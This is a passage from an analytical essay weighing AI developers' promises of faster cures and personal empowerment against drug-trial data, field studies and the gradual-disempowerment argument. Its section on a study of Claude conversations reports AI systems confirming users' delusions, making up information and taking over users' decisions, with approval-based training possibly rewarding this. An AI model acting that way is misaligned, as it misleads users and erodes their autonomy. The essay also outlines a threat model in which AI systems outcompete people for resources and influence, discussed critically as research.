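These reasons are suggestive but weaker than they look. Scientists who succeed once get better laboratories and more staff, which help them succeed again. Histories of science rarely cover the low-budget afterthoughts that failed, so the successful ones are a biased sample. Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which he says biologists had known about since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system. But in 1987 they had only seen odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. They did not propose a link between the repeats and immunity until 2005, and an experiment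 confirmed it in 2007. Gene editing followed within about five years. A brilliant reader might have guessed the repeats' function sooner, but for most of that period biologists lacked the data they needed.

History also gives some reason to doubt that better tools quickly lead to new treatments. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same decades the cost of sequencing DNA collapsed and chemists learned to make and screen compounds thousands of times faster. Amodei could fairly reply that this trend reflects cost and is a poor guide to how good the drugs are, and that powerful AI, unlike a sequencing machine, would do the later steps too. But his forecast then depends on AI improving the whole process from discovery to patient.

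His forecast for cancer goes further than his own method supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and by 87 percent in 100. A fall of 95 percent would take almost 150 years, so compressing a century of progress into a decade would not be enough. AI would also have to make each "year" more productive than the years before it.

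### The reply from Novartis

Vas Narasimhan is the chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis and sits on the board of the AI company Anthropic. In an interview for the Financial Times' *Novartis rejects AI industry hopes to cure cancer* (2026), he dismissed the idea that AI will cure cancer within five to ten years. According to newmoney's *Novartis*, a Greek account of the interview, he predicted that over the next decade AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to 8. He also hoped it could raise the share of drugs entering human trials that succeed from 8 to 12 percent.

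Of every 100 candidates that enter human trials, then, 12 would reach patients instead of 8, and each would arrive four years sooner. To estimate the total effect, suppose the industry starts a steady stream of new projects today, enough to send 100 candidates a year into human trials.

| Years from now | Drugs approved at today's rates | Drugs approved at Narasimhan's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 24 |
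| 15 | 24 | 84 |
| 20 | 64 | 144 |
| 30 | 144 | 264 |

The gain looks enormous at first because of the four-year head start. The ratio later falls towards one and a half, since a shorter process brings every drug forward but does not increase the number that finish each year. The table also slightly overstates the gain from AI, because it applies the better rates from the first day, while Narasimhan expects the industry to need a decade to reach them.

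Translated crudely into approvals, Amodei's tenfold rate would mean 80 drugs a year instead of 8. At a success rate of 12 percent, companies would have to put about 667 candidates into trials for every 100 they test today. He also thinks that a drug that works well could get through trials in about a year, which would mean about 720 drugs in the first ten years, thirty times as many as on Narasimhan's figures. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Amodei, because he counts discoveries, and a single cure for Alzheimer's disease would be worth more than dozens of drugs that each add a few weeks of life. But the gap is far too wide to be explained by a difference in counting.

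### Why trials matter so much

Most of the gap comes from testing in people. According to Narasimhan, the discovery stage takes about four years on average, and AI might save up to two of those years. If the whole process takes 12 years, an AI that made discovery ten times faster would shorten it only to 8.4 years. Even instant discovery would leave eight years of other work. Amodei's forecast can come true only if trials also become much shorter.

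Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it helps. A common rule of thumb supports this. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold, a trial with two equal groups needs about 16/d² patients in each, where d is the average improvement divided by the normal spread between patients. Testing a weak drug with d = 0.2 takes about 400 patients per group, while testing a strong one with d = 0.8 takes about 25. A small, quick trial could therefore be enough to show that a true cure works, and Amodei points out that COVID vaccines took only nine months.

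A small trial can show that a drug works without showing that it is safe. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000, but they can't rule it out. Some harms also take years to appear. People dying of an untreatable disease may reasonably accept these risks, but healthy people who would take a drug for decades to prevent Alzheimer's have much less reason to. So Amodei's argument is strongest for cures for deadly diseases and weakest for prevention and slowing aging, which are a large part of what he promises. He recognises the problem with aging and hopes that researchers will find biological markers that show early whether a treatment works.

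Narasimhan's deeper objection is that scientists know too little about the human body. According to newmoney, he told the Financial Times that they understand only about 5 percent of what happens in it, and that AI models learn programming and language so well because people understand a much larger share of those. He thinks companies will still have to test drugs in animals and then in people throughout this period. But he also said development could accelerate enormously if regulators became convinced that a model can predict with great certainty how a drug will behave in the body. Amodei wants the same thing, but they disagree about how soon anyone could have such a model. Narasimhan guessed that the truth lies between the AI companies' hopes and his own industry's caution.

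Both men could be right, since Amodei's forecast starts when powerful AI arrives and Narasimhan's decade starts now. But in a September 2026 post that Mint quoted, Amodei wrote that it may be possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years. If he was counting from the date of the post, the two forecasts conflict.

Other executives were blunter. Mint reports that Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said a technology leader's claim that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease in seven years was "complete BS." He said Vertex had asked roughly 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug. George Yancopoulos, the chief scientist of Regeneron, does not believe that AI will cut drug development from 15 years to 5. In CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, Aliza Apple of Eli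 Lilly said it would be great for the AI companies to cure one disease before talking about the rest.

These executives know how drugs fail, but they aren't neutral. Anthropic has opened its own laboratory, and the chief scientist of the British company GSK calls it a competitor. Leiden's test also applies to the AI that companies have sold to Vertex so far, whereas Amodei's claim is about systems that do not exist yet. It is reasonable to trust the executives more on how long trials take than on what future models will be able to do.

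### AI-designed drugs in human trials

According to Mint, no company founded to discover drugs with AI had won approval for one from the US Food and Drug Administration by late November 2026, and only a few, such as Insilico Medicine and Generate Biomedicines, had drugs in late-stage trials. CNA reports that in March 2026 researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing at 69 companies, most of them in early trials. The count had been about 117 eight months before. That is steady, moderate growth of perhaps 15 percent a year, but few drugs that companies began designing with the newest models would have reached patients yet.

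Drugs are normally tested in three phases. In phase I, researchers give the drug to a small number of people to check its safety and how the body handles it. In phase II, they look for signs that it works and for the right dose, and in phase III they test it on many more patients. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that entered trials from 2015 on, 67 of which were still in trials in 2023. Close to 90 percent of those that completed phase I succeeded, compared with 40 to 65 percent of drugs in the past. The phase II success rate was about 40 percent, the same as usual.

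If the phase I gain were real and nothing else changed, it would raise the overall success rate from 8 percent to between 11 and 18 percent. Narasimhan's hope of 12 percent is modest by this measure. But Bender and colleagues, cited in the same review, point out that most of these projects worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The companies may have picked easier drugs. Passing phase I also does not show that a drug is effective, and AI has not yet done better than older methods at finding effective drugs. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, another review, warns against reading the growing list of AI-assisted drugs in trials as evidence that AI raises success rates.

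The best single piece of evidence is rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used one AI system to pick the protein TNIK as the target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's own paper, reports that it took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a molecule ready for the last tests before human trials. A phase I trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug safe and tolerable.

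Insilico next ran a randomised trial in China in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports the results. For 12 weeks, 17 of the 71 patients took a placebo and the other 54 were split equally between three doses of the drug. The researchers measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath. The average rose by 98.4 ml (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) in the placebo group.

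An improvement in a disease that normally only gets worse is encouraging, but the groups were tiny. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with a range of uncertainty from slightly below zero to nearly 250 ml, so chance could still explain it. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, against three of the 17 on placebo, which might also be chance with so few patients. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive. The trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether the drug keeps people alive. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a second trial planned in the United States, with 60 patients and again up to 12 weeks of treatment. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review of October 2026, still leaves it to later trials to confirm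 that the drug works.

Other AI-assisted drugs have done worse. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several setbacks from 2023 and 2024. Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, Exscientia dropped a program after a competitor's data suggested that the approach would not work well, and BenevolentAI cut its workforce by 30 percent after its leading drug failed. Such cases, which critics sometimes cite as proof that AI drug discovery is hype, prove little because nearly nine in ten conventionally developed drugs also fail in trials. Finding out whether AI raises the odds of success would require comparing many AI-designed drugs with conventional drugs of the same difficulty, and too few trials have been completed to do this.

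### The time savings companies report

Drug companies report large time savings before human trials begin. Novartis told CNA that its average time from starting a project to having a drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. Novo Nordisk said it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing new molecules instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight. Together, these changes would cut the work from 64 weeks to about 12. Sanofi expects AI to cut early discovery by 20 to 25 percent within two years and perhaps by half within five.

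Some savings come later in the process. In *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials and regulatory submissions* (Fick and Erman, 2026), a Novartis executive describes preparing a 14,000-person trial of the cholesterol drug Leqvio. With AI, choosing the hospitals took a two-hour meeting instead of the usual four to six weeks. But a trial that counts heart attacks still takes years, because it must wait for people to have them. GSK aims to speed up all its trials by 15 percent. Sanofi says it saved at least a year on the asthma treatment lunsekimig because an AI-enabled analysis let it skip a study to select the dose. Amodei and Narasimhan both say that savings of this kind, in which a prediction replaces an experiment on people, would change the pace of medicine.

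All of these numbers come from the companies, which want to show investors that they are becoming more efficient. None comes with a comparison group, so projects may have become faster for other reasons. People in the industry disagree about how much difference the savings make. MSD's AI chief says that AI-led discovery has doubled the company's development pipeline in two years, according to Business Standard's *Global pharma uses AI to speed drug timelines, but adoption remains uneven*, while the founder of Miltenyi Biotec says that AI has so far had limited impact on products reaching the clinic. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile the count of 129 drugs, expects many more AI drugs to enter trials within three years, but he does not expect faster approvals because human trials and regulators remain bottlenecks.

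Most of these bottlenecks are absent in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but nobody has to grow cells or follow patients for years. AI can therefore make and correct thousands of attempts while a biologist waits for one experiment. For the same reason, fast progress in mathematics is poor evidence that medicine will advance as quickly.

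### Could AI make science worse?

Some critics, including the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, think AI could slow science down. In their 2025 essay "Could AI slow science?", they point out that scientists publish vastly more papers than they did a century ago, but by most measures progress has stayed level or slowed. If the bottleneck is in checking, understanding and absorbing new work, tools that help people write papers faster will add to the backlog. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the traffic jam.

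They also worry that researchers who use AI without understanding it will make mistakes. In an earlier survey, the pair found that one common error, in which information about the answers leaks into a model's training data, had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. They fear, too, that accurate predictions will make scientists content with bad theories. Astronomers who believed that the sun goes round the earth could predict the planets' positions quite well by adding more circles to their model, and a powerful prediction tool might have kept them using that model for longer.

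Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41.3 million research papers for an article that *Nature* published in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But their use of AI may be bad for science as a whole, because research that used it covered a range of topics almost 5 percent narrower and led to 22 percent less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data.

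Something similar seems to be happening in medicine. Alex Devereson, a McKinsey partner who works on AI in drug development, told Mint that money is going to the easiest problems instead of the most important ones. His example was drugs that act on parts of the body they were not meant to affect. Such safety problems cause about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of development, and current models struggle to predict them. *Computer-aided drug discovery* likewise attributes the large number of cancer drugs among AI-assisted candidates to abundant data on certain cancer targets.

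There are good replies. Scientists who adopt AI early may be more ambitious than their colleagues, which would partly explain both their output and their choice of topics. A 5 percent narrowing is also worth accepting if the work is much better. And nearly all the papers in the *Nature* study describe AI that analyses existing data, whereas Amodei says he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new ways of measuring. Such a system could collect data where there is none.

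This reply answers the worry about topics better than the worry about the tollbooth. A million virtual biologists would produce far more findings than human scientists could read, so other AI systems would have to check them, and people would have to decide how far to trust those systems. Kapoor and Narayanan show only that more output isn't the same as more progress, not that AI will slow science. But that is enough to make the number of papers, drug candidates or proofs a bad measure of how much AI has helped people.

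### Which benefits need a more powerful model?

Much of AI's benefit to medicine may come from existing systems or from specialised ones like AlphaFold, which would weaken the case for racing to build stronger general models. The evidence for this objection is fairly strong.

Insilico, for example, found rentosertib's target and designed the molecule with its own drug-discovery software before ChatGPT existed. In Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’*, AstraZeneca says that Reinvent, its open-source system for designing molecules, has halved the time it needs to identify promising structures. The company also uses a program that examines images of tumor tissue to find the lung cancer patients most likely to benefit from a drug. In BioSpace's *AI Is Changing Pharma’s Bottom Line Now*, Apple says that Eli Lilly concentrates on what is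 useful today, such as predicting how molecules will behave, and isn't trying to work at the frontier of AI models.

General models also help, but mostly with work that current versions can do. Fick and Erman describe companies using AI to draft and cross-check thousands of pages of documents for regulators and to find trial participants. To do more of this, a company needs better software around the model and staff who know how to use it, rather than a system that outperforms Nobel laureates.

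A shortage of data may limit progress more than the models do. Sanofi's head of computational research told CNA that a model breaks down very quickly without data to train on, and that extending the gains beyond the diseases where the company has the most of its own data may take some time. Yet neither Sanofi nor Novo Nordisk gives its private data to frontier AI developers for training. If drug companies pooled what they know about failed compounds, existing methods might improve a good deal without any advance in general AI.

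More powerful models would still be needed for the virtual biologist and whatever it might discover. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle "with a narrow tool in a narrow domain", and he has a point. AlphaFold worked because biologists had already chosen the problem and spent decades collecting known protein shapes for it to learn from. No specialised tool would have revealed that an odd feature of bacteria could edit human genes. If medical progress depends on discoveries of that kind, general intelligence may be what medicine lacks, and patients would have an interest in getting it soon.

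But nobody has yet shown this. Showing it would require giving general AI systems and human scientists with specialised tools the same unsolved problems and the same amount of time, then testing both sides' proposals in laboratories. A developer could also run a virtual biologist under supervision for hospitals and universities without selling it to the public, and patients would lose little if the public had no access to it.

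Speed still has value despite the drug makers' objections. Suppose a powerful model would find a cure in 2029, and testing the cure takes six years. If the model arrives a year earlier, patients get the cure in 2034 instead of 2035. Slow trials delay the cure in both cases, but patients still get it a year sooner. The gain shrinks only if the new drug has to wait for patients, trial sites or reviewers, or if someone with a specialised tool would have found the cure by then anyway. Both seem likely for some diseases and unlikely for others. So faster AI progress could save lives, though probably far fewer over the next decade than Amodei's forecast implies.

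Amodei himself gives a reason for not putting speed first. He writes that he usually talks about AI's risks because people's actions can greatly change how likely those risks are, whereas market forces make the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, unless the risks derail everything. If he is right, a developer who wants to help future patients may do more for them by preventing a disaster than by releasing the next model sooner.

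## Does access to AI give people more power over their lives?

Cures are only part of the good that AI developers promise. They also expect AI to give ordinary people more power over their own lives, and this benefit could arrive much sooner than a cure, since nobody has to run a clinical trial before an office worker opens a chatbot. But people who talk about empowerment may mean any of three things:

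- Capability: a person can do something she could not do before, or do it better.
- Autonomy: she forms her own judgments and acts on her own values.
- Collective say: she has a share in the decisions a society makes together, including decisions about AI.

If a landlord wants to raise a tenant's rent, a chatbot that helps her write a good legal letter adds to her capability. If it also encourages her to start a long fight when she would rather move closer to her sister, it reduces her autonomy, even if she wins. Her say over the city's rent laws depends on her vote, her allies and how much politicians need them, and a better letter does little to change that. So a study showing that chatbots improve tenants' letters would be good evidence of greater capability, but not of greater autonomy or a greater say in the law.

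### A personal AI for everyone

In OpenAI's June 2026 plan, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Electric light lengthened the day, and pumps and refrigerators took over some of the hardest housework. They write that AI could similarly help someone make sense of a medical bill, start a small business or care for an aging parent. They don't want to automate everything, which they say would be unfulfilling and dangerous. People would still decide what is worth doing.

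In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says he wants everyone to have a superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps them reach their goals, be better friends and become the people they aspire to be. People would use it through devices such as glasses that take in what the wearer sees and hears. By contrast, he says, others in the industry, whom he doesn't name, want to direct superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on "a dole of its output".

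Both companies promise that AI will make people more capable and let them pursue goals they choose themselves. But a system that knows someone deeply is well placed to change her goals as well as serve them. Meta earns almost all its money from advertisers, who pay to influence what people want.

OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki also argue that access matters because concentrated power makes societies fragile and the safer future is one where power is "broadly distributed". This argument does not show that access distributes power, and NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* notes that the plan contains no detailed roadmap. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* raises a similar objection to Altman's essay *Three Observations*, in which he hoped that anyone in 2035 could command as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. Good ideas often meet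 resistance in political and economic institutions, and large inequalities of power could survive even if nearly everyone had a genius on call.

### AI in Nairobi's clinics

Some of the best field evidence on capability comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green light if all seems well, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red one, which the clinician must acknowledge, for a serious problem. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. The tool prompted the clinical officer to check his heart, and she heard signs of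 a possible congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent him home.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

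*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, funded by the Gates Foundation and designed mainly to find out whether patients benefit. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who treated 9,691 patients. A review of 2,000 visits again found better diagnoses and treatment plans with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with an uncertainty range of 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

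WEMU reports this as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which is a little misleading because the decrease appears only after the adjustment. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the station that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care. This trial still makes a large benefit unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more for every 1,000 patients. At four cents a patient, preventing even a few failures would be good value. The gain could be smaller in richer countries, where care is already better, and researchers quoted in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* say this still needs study.

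Penda's clinicians became better at their work, but their patients didn't necessarily gain more control over their own care. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and a patient can receive a better diagnosis without having more choice about what happens next. The clinicians' autonomy also limited the benefit, because they were free to ignore the tool. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, they fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases. An expert panel rated about 92 percent of those alerts safe and appropriate, but considered the clinicians' decisions about them justified only 28 percent of the time.

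### Learning with AI

In experiments with students, the measured benefit of AI depends heavily on whether they can still use it during the test. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who could use a language model picked the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, against 32.4 percent for the control group. In one case, 85 percent of the students with AI got the answer and nobody without it did. The trial shows a large gain in what students can do with a model's help, but it doesn't show that they became better at diagnosis themselves.

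In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without. They then tested everyone without AI, immediately and a week later. Students who had used AI scored higher on the first test and, by a smaller margin, on the second. The gains lasted for those who had used it as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. The researchers randomised access to AI, but students apparently chose how to use it, so part of this difference may come from differences between the students who chose each use.

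Outside the laboratory, students often seem to take the shortcut. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) examined 3.2 million learning sessions over ten years on ALEKS, an online mathematics program. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that students answer by drawing on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, time spent on the word problems fell by 26.9 percent among college students and 31.3 percent among high-school students, but did not fall measurably among fifth-graders. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude from a separate set of placement tests that students also learn less. Both authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS and has an interest in students doing their own exercises on it.

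These findings are compatible, because AI can teach well and students with a deadline can also use it to avoid learning. Losing a skill doesn't always make a person less powerful. Few people are worse off because satellite navigation has replaced steering by the stars. The loss matters more when someone needs the skill to check the AI's answer, or to manage without the AI when she can no longer afford the subscription.

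### Work, and who gains from it

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Less experienced agents improved the most, while the best ones became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong workers, which supports the developers' hope that it will help people who have had fewer chances.

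Workers don't necessarily gain power from this. A call center that needed 100 agents could handle the same calls with 87 if each did 15 percent more. It might keep all 100 and pay them better if demand grew, but if demand stayed flat, 13 would be looking for work and the others might not dare to ask for a raise. The assistant also passed on some of the best agents' habits to everyone else, which made the best agents easier to replace.

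*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their earnings and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their working time on average, but had no detectable effect on earnings or hours through 2024. This eases worries about early job losses, though it will disappoint anyone who expected higher productivity to raise wages quickly. The result is a weak guide to the future because the chatbots of 2024 mostly helped with parts of a job, while later systems can carry out much longer tasks on their own.

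### Autonomy in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure autonomy itself. Working partly at Anthropic, they used Claude models to classify 1.5 million of people's conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a conversation seldom shows what someone values, they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment.

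Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Some users had the AI write their romantic messages, sent them word for word, and regretted it. "It wasn't me", one wrote. These users gained capability, since they could send more fluent messages than they would have written themselves, but they lost some autonomy.

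Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to the average one. A developer that trains its models on users' approval may therefore be rewarding them for taking over people's decisions. Satisfaction surveys and growing sales are also poor evidence of autonomy for this reason. In conversations with user feedback, the worrying patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know why.

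The study has clear limits. The AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose test on a scale with only four levels. The study also did not compare AI with friends, horoscopes or internet forums, whose advice can be just as flattering and much crueler. And because it looked for disempowerment, it did not count the people whom Claude helped to think more clearly. On this evidence, AI leaves most users' autonomy intact in most conversations and does real damage in a few. At 100 million conversations a day, though, the rate for severe distortion of reality would still mean about 76,000 cases.

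### Gradual disempowerment

Two of that study's researchers had earlier helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the most influential argument that people could lose their collective say even while every user gains. The argument starts from the question of why economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, and it does not assume that any AI system rebels or that its abilities suddenly jump.

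People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Even dictators depend on some of this. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers historically pushed states to build schools and extend political rights.

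If AI does the work, governments and companies need people less. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay it little. Companies and states that keep people in important roles out of principle fall behind rivals that do not. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to resist losing it in others. For example, a company that grew rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against laws that would protect them.

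People could become richer and less influential at the same time. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, so imagine an economy of 100 in which households spend 70. Suppose that after decades of AI-driven growth, the economy reaches 2,000 and households spend 140. They can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 percent to 7, and AI systems and their owners direct the rest. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

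If this argument is right, none of the evidence about users, students and workers can refute it. Satisfied customers are to be expected in the early stages, and in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while before they collapse. This makes the argument hard to test, which is a weakness. But the argument would start to look wrong if AI did more and more of the work while wages kept their share of national income and governments still got most of their revenue from ordinary people.

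The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of politics, describing only feedback that makes matters worse and a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organise, strike and vote. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. But he also thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself cause the worst disruption.

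He is right that the slide is not inevitable. But a strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a general strike by people whose work no longer matters would put no pressure on employers. Resistance of this kind is strongest while human labor is still valuable, so his objection is best read as a reason to act early.

The example of pensioners suggests that legal rights can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. Few pensioners work, yet many governments spend more on them than on any other group, because they vote in large numbers. The comparison has limits, since today's workers expect to become pensioners and the officials who pay out the money are human. Norway is another hopeful case, because it has lived partly on oil money for half a century and remains one of the most democratic countries. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and countries that struck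 oil under a monarchy or a dictatorship have often stayed that way. If AI income works similarly, it matters a great deal whether people secure their rights and their share of ownership before they lose their bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares in companies or a basic income could keep people prosperous, but they expect people's role in economic decisions to shrink anyway. That seems too quick, because voting shares in an AI company give people a say in how it is run, which an allowance from the company does not, and a society could choose to spread such shares widely. Their argument shows how people could lose influence and why good products would not prevent it, but it gives no strong reason to think that the loss is likely.

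### Does a subscription share power?

OpenAI's comparison of AI with electricity is more instructive than its plan suggests. In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had power from the grid, because private companies saw little profit in running lines to rural areas. Many of the others later got it from customer-owned cooperatives, with loans from the federal government. Those farmers got both electricity and a vote on how their supplier ran its business.

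Someone who rents access to an AI model gains capability only for as long as she pays and the developer is willing to provide it. The developer sets the price and the limits on use, can suddenly change how the model behaves, and can close her account. Competition helps somewhat. Korom and colleagues explain that Penda designed AI Consult so that it could easily switch to another company's model. This gives the clinics some protection against a price rise. But being able to switch suppliers does not give the clinics or their patients any say in what the suppliers build next.

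A developer shares more power when it publishes a model's weights, because it can't take back the copies that other people, including criminals, run. In his letter promising superintelligence for everyone, Zuckerberg also writes that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a sign that the company might retreat from open models. Zuckerberg's caution may well be justified, but it means that he promises people personal power while withholding the weights of the most capable systems, the form of access that would make people least dependent on Meta.

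Even when a model's weights are published, how much people can do with it depends on their computing power. If every citizen can run one copy of a model and a company can run ten million, the company has far more power, even though they all have the same technology. The Decoder reports that Altman has suggested a "compute budget" for everyone. This would address part of the problem, but citizens would still depend on whoever handed out the budget.

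Wide access to AI still offers some protection against tyranny. Journalists, trade unions and opposition parties are better off with capable AI, and the world would be far more dangerous if only a government or a single company had it. Access makes the worst concentrations of power harder to achieve, but it does not by itself give people a say in decisions.

### What a faster rollout adds

Spreading existing models, releasing finished ones sooner and building stronger ones sooner affect people's power over their lives differently, but advocates of speed treat them as much the same thing.

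Penda's experience mostly supports spreading the tools that already exist. Its tool ran on a model from August 2024, and OpenAI wrote in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor". In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts corrected only slightly more of the problems than clinicians who couldn't. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and they began to act on many more alerts. Years earlier, Penda had used simple reminders without AI, along with other efforts to improve care, to raise compliance with medical guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. A clinic without such a tool has much to gain from getting one soon, but it doesn't need the next frontier model to do so.

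There is a better argument that releasing finished models sooner prevents power from concentrating. While a developer keeps a model to itself, only its own staff can use it, perhaps to build the next one. But the developer's advantage depends on how fast its models are improving as well as how long it waits to release them. A company that tests every model for six months before release is always six months ahead of the public, but if its models improve half as fast, its lead in capability is roughly half as large. Slower development can therefore also keep power from concentrating, if the company's rivals slow down too.

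Building stronger models sooner is the hardest approach to defend as a way of giving people a say. It could give more capable help to people who can't afford a lawyer or a tutor, and they have a real interest in not waiting. But it leaves less time for schools to work out how students should use AI, for unions to negotiate over it, and for legislatures to decide who will own the income it produces. OpenAI accepts a version of this point in its June plan, where it calls for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when society, safety work and alignment need time to catch up.

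## How much risk would justify avoiding a year's delay?

About 62 million people die each year. If AI could one day prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions more deaths, while human extinction would kill more than eight billion people. The third premise in the case for speed, that it is better for AI's benefits to come sooner, therefore depends on how much a faster schedule adds to the risk of extinction. Philosophers and economists have modeled this tradeoff, and their answers range from launching immediately despite a 95 percent chance of extinction to waiting millions of years.

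Much of that range comes from disagreement about whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, in this case people alive today. On an impersonal view, all welfare counts equally, including that of people who may never exist.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

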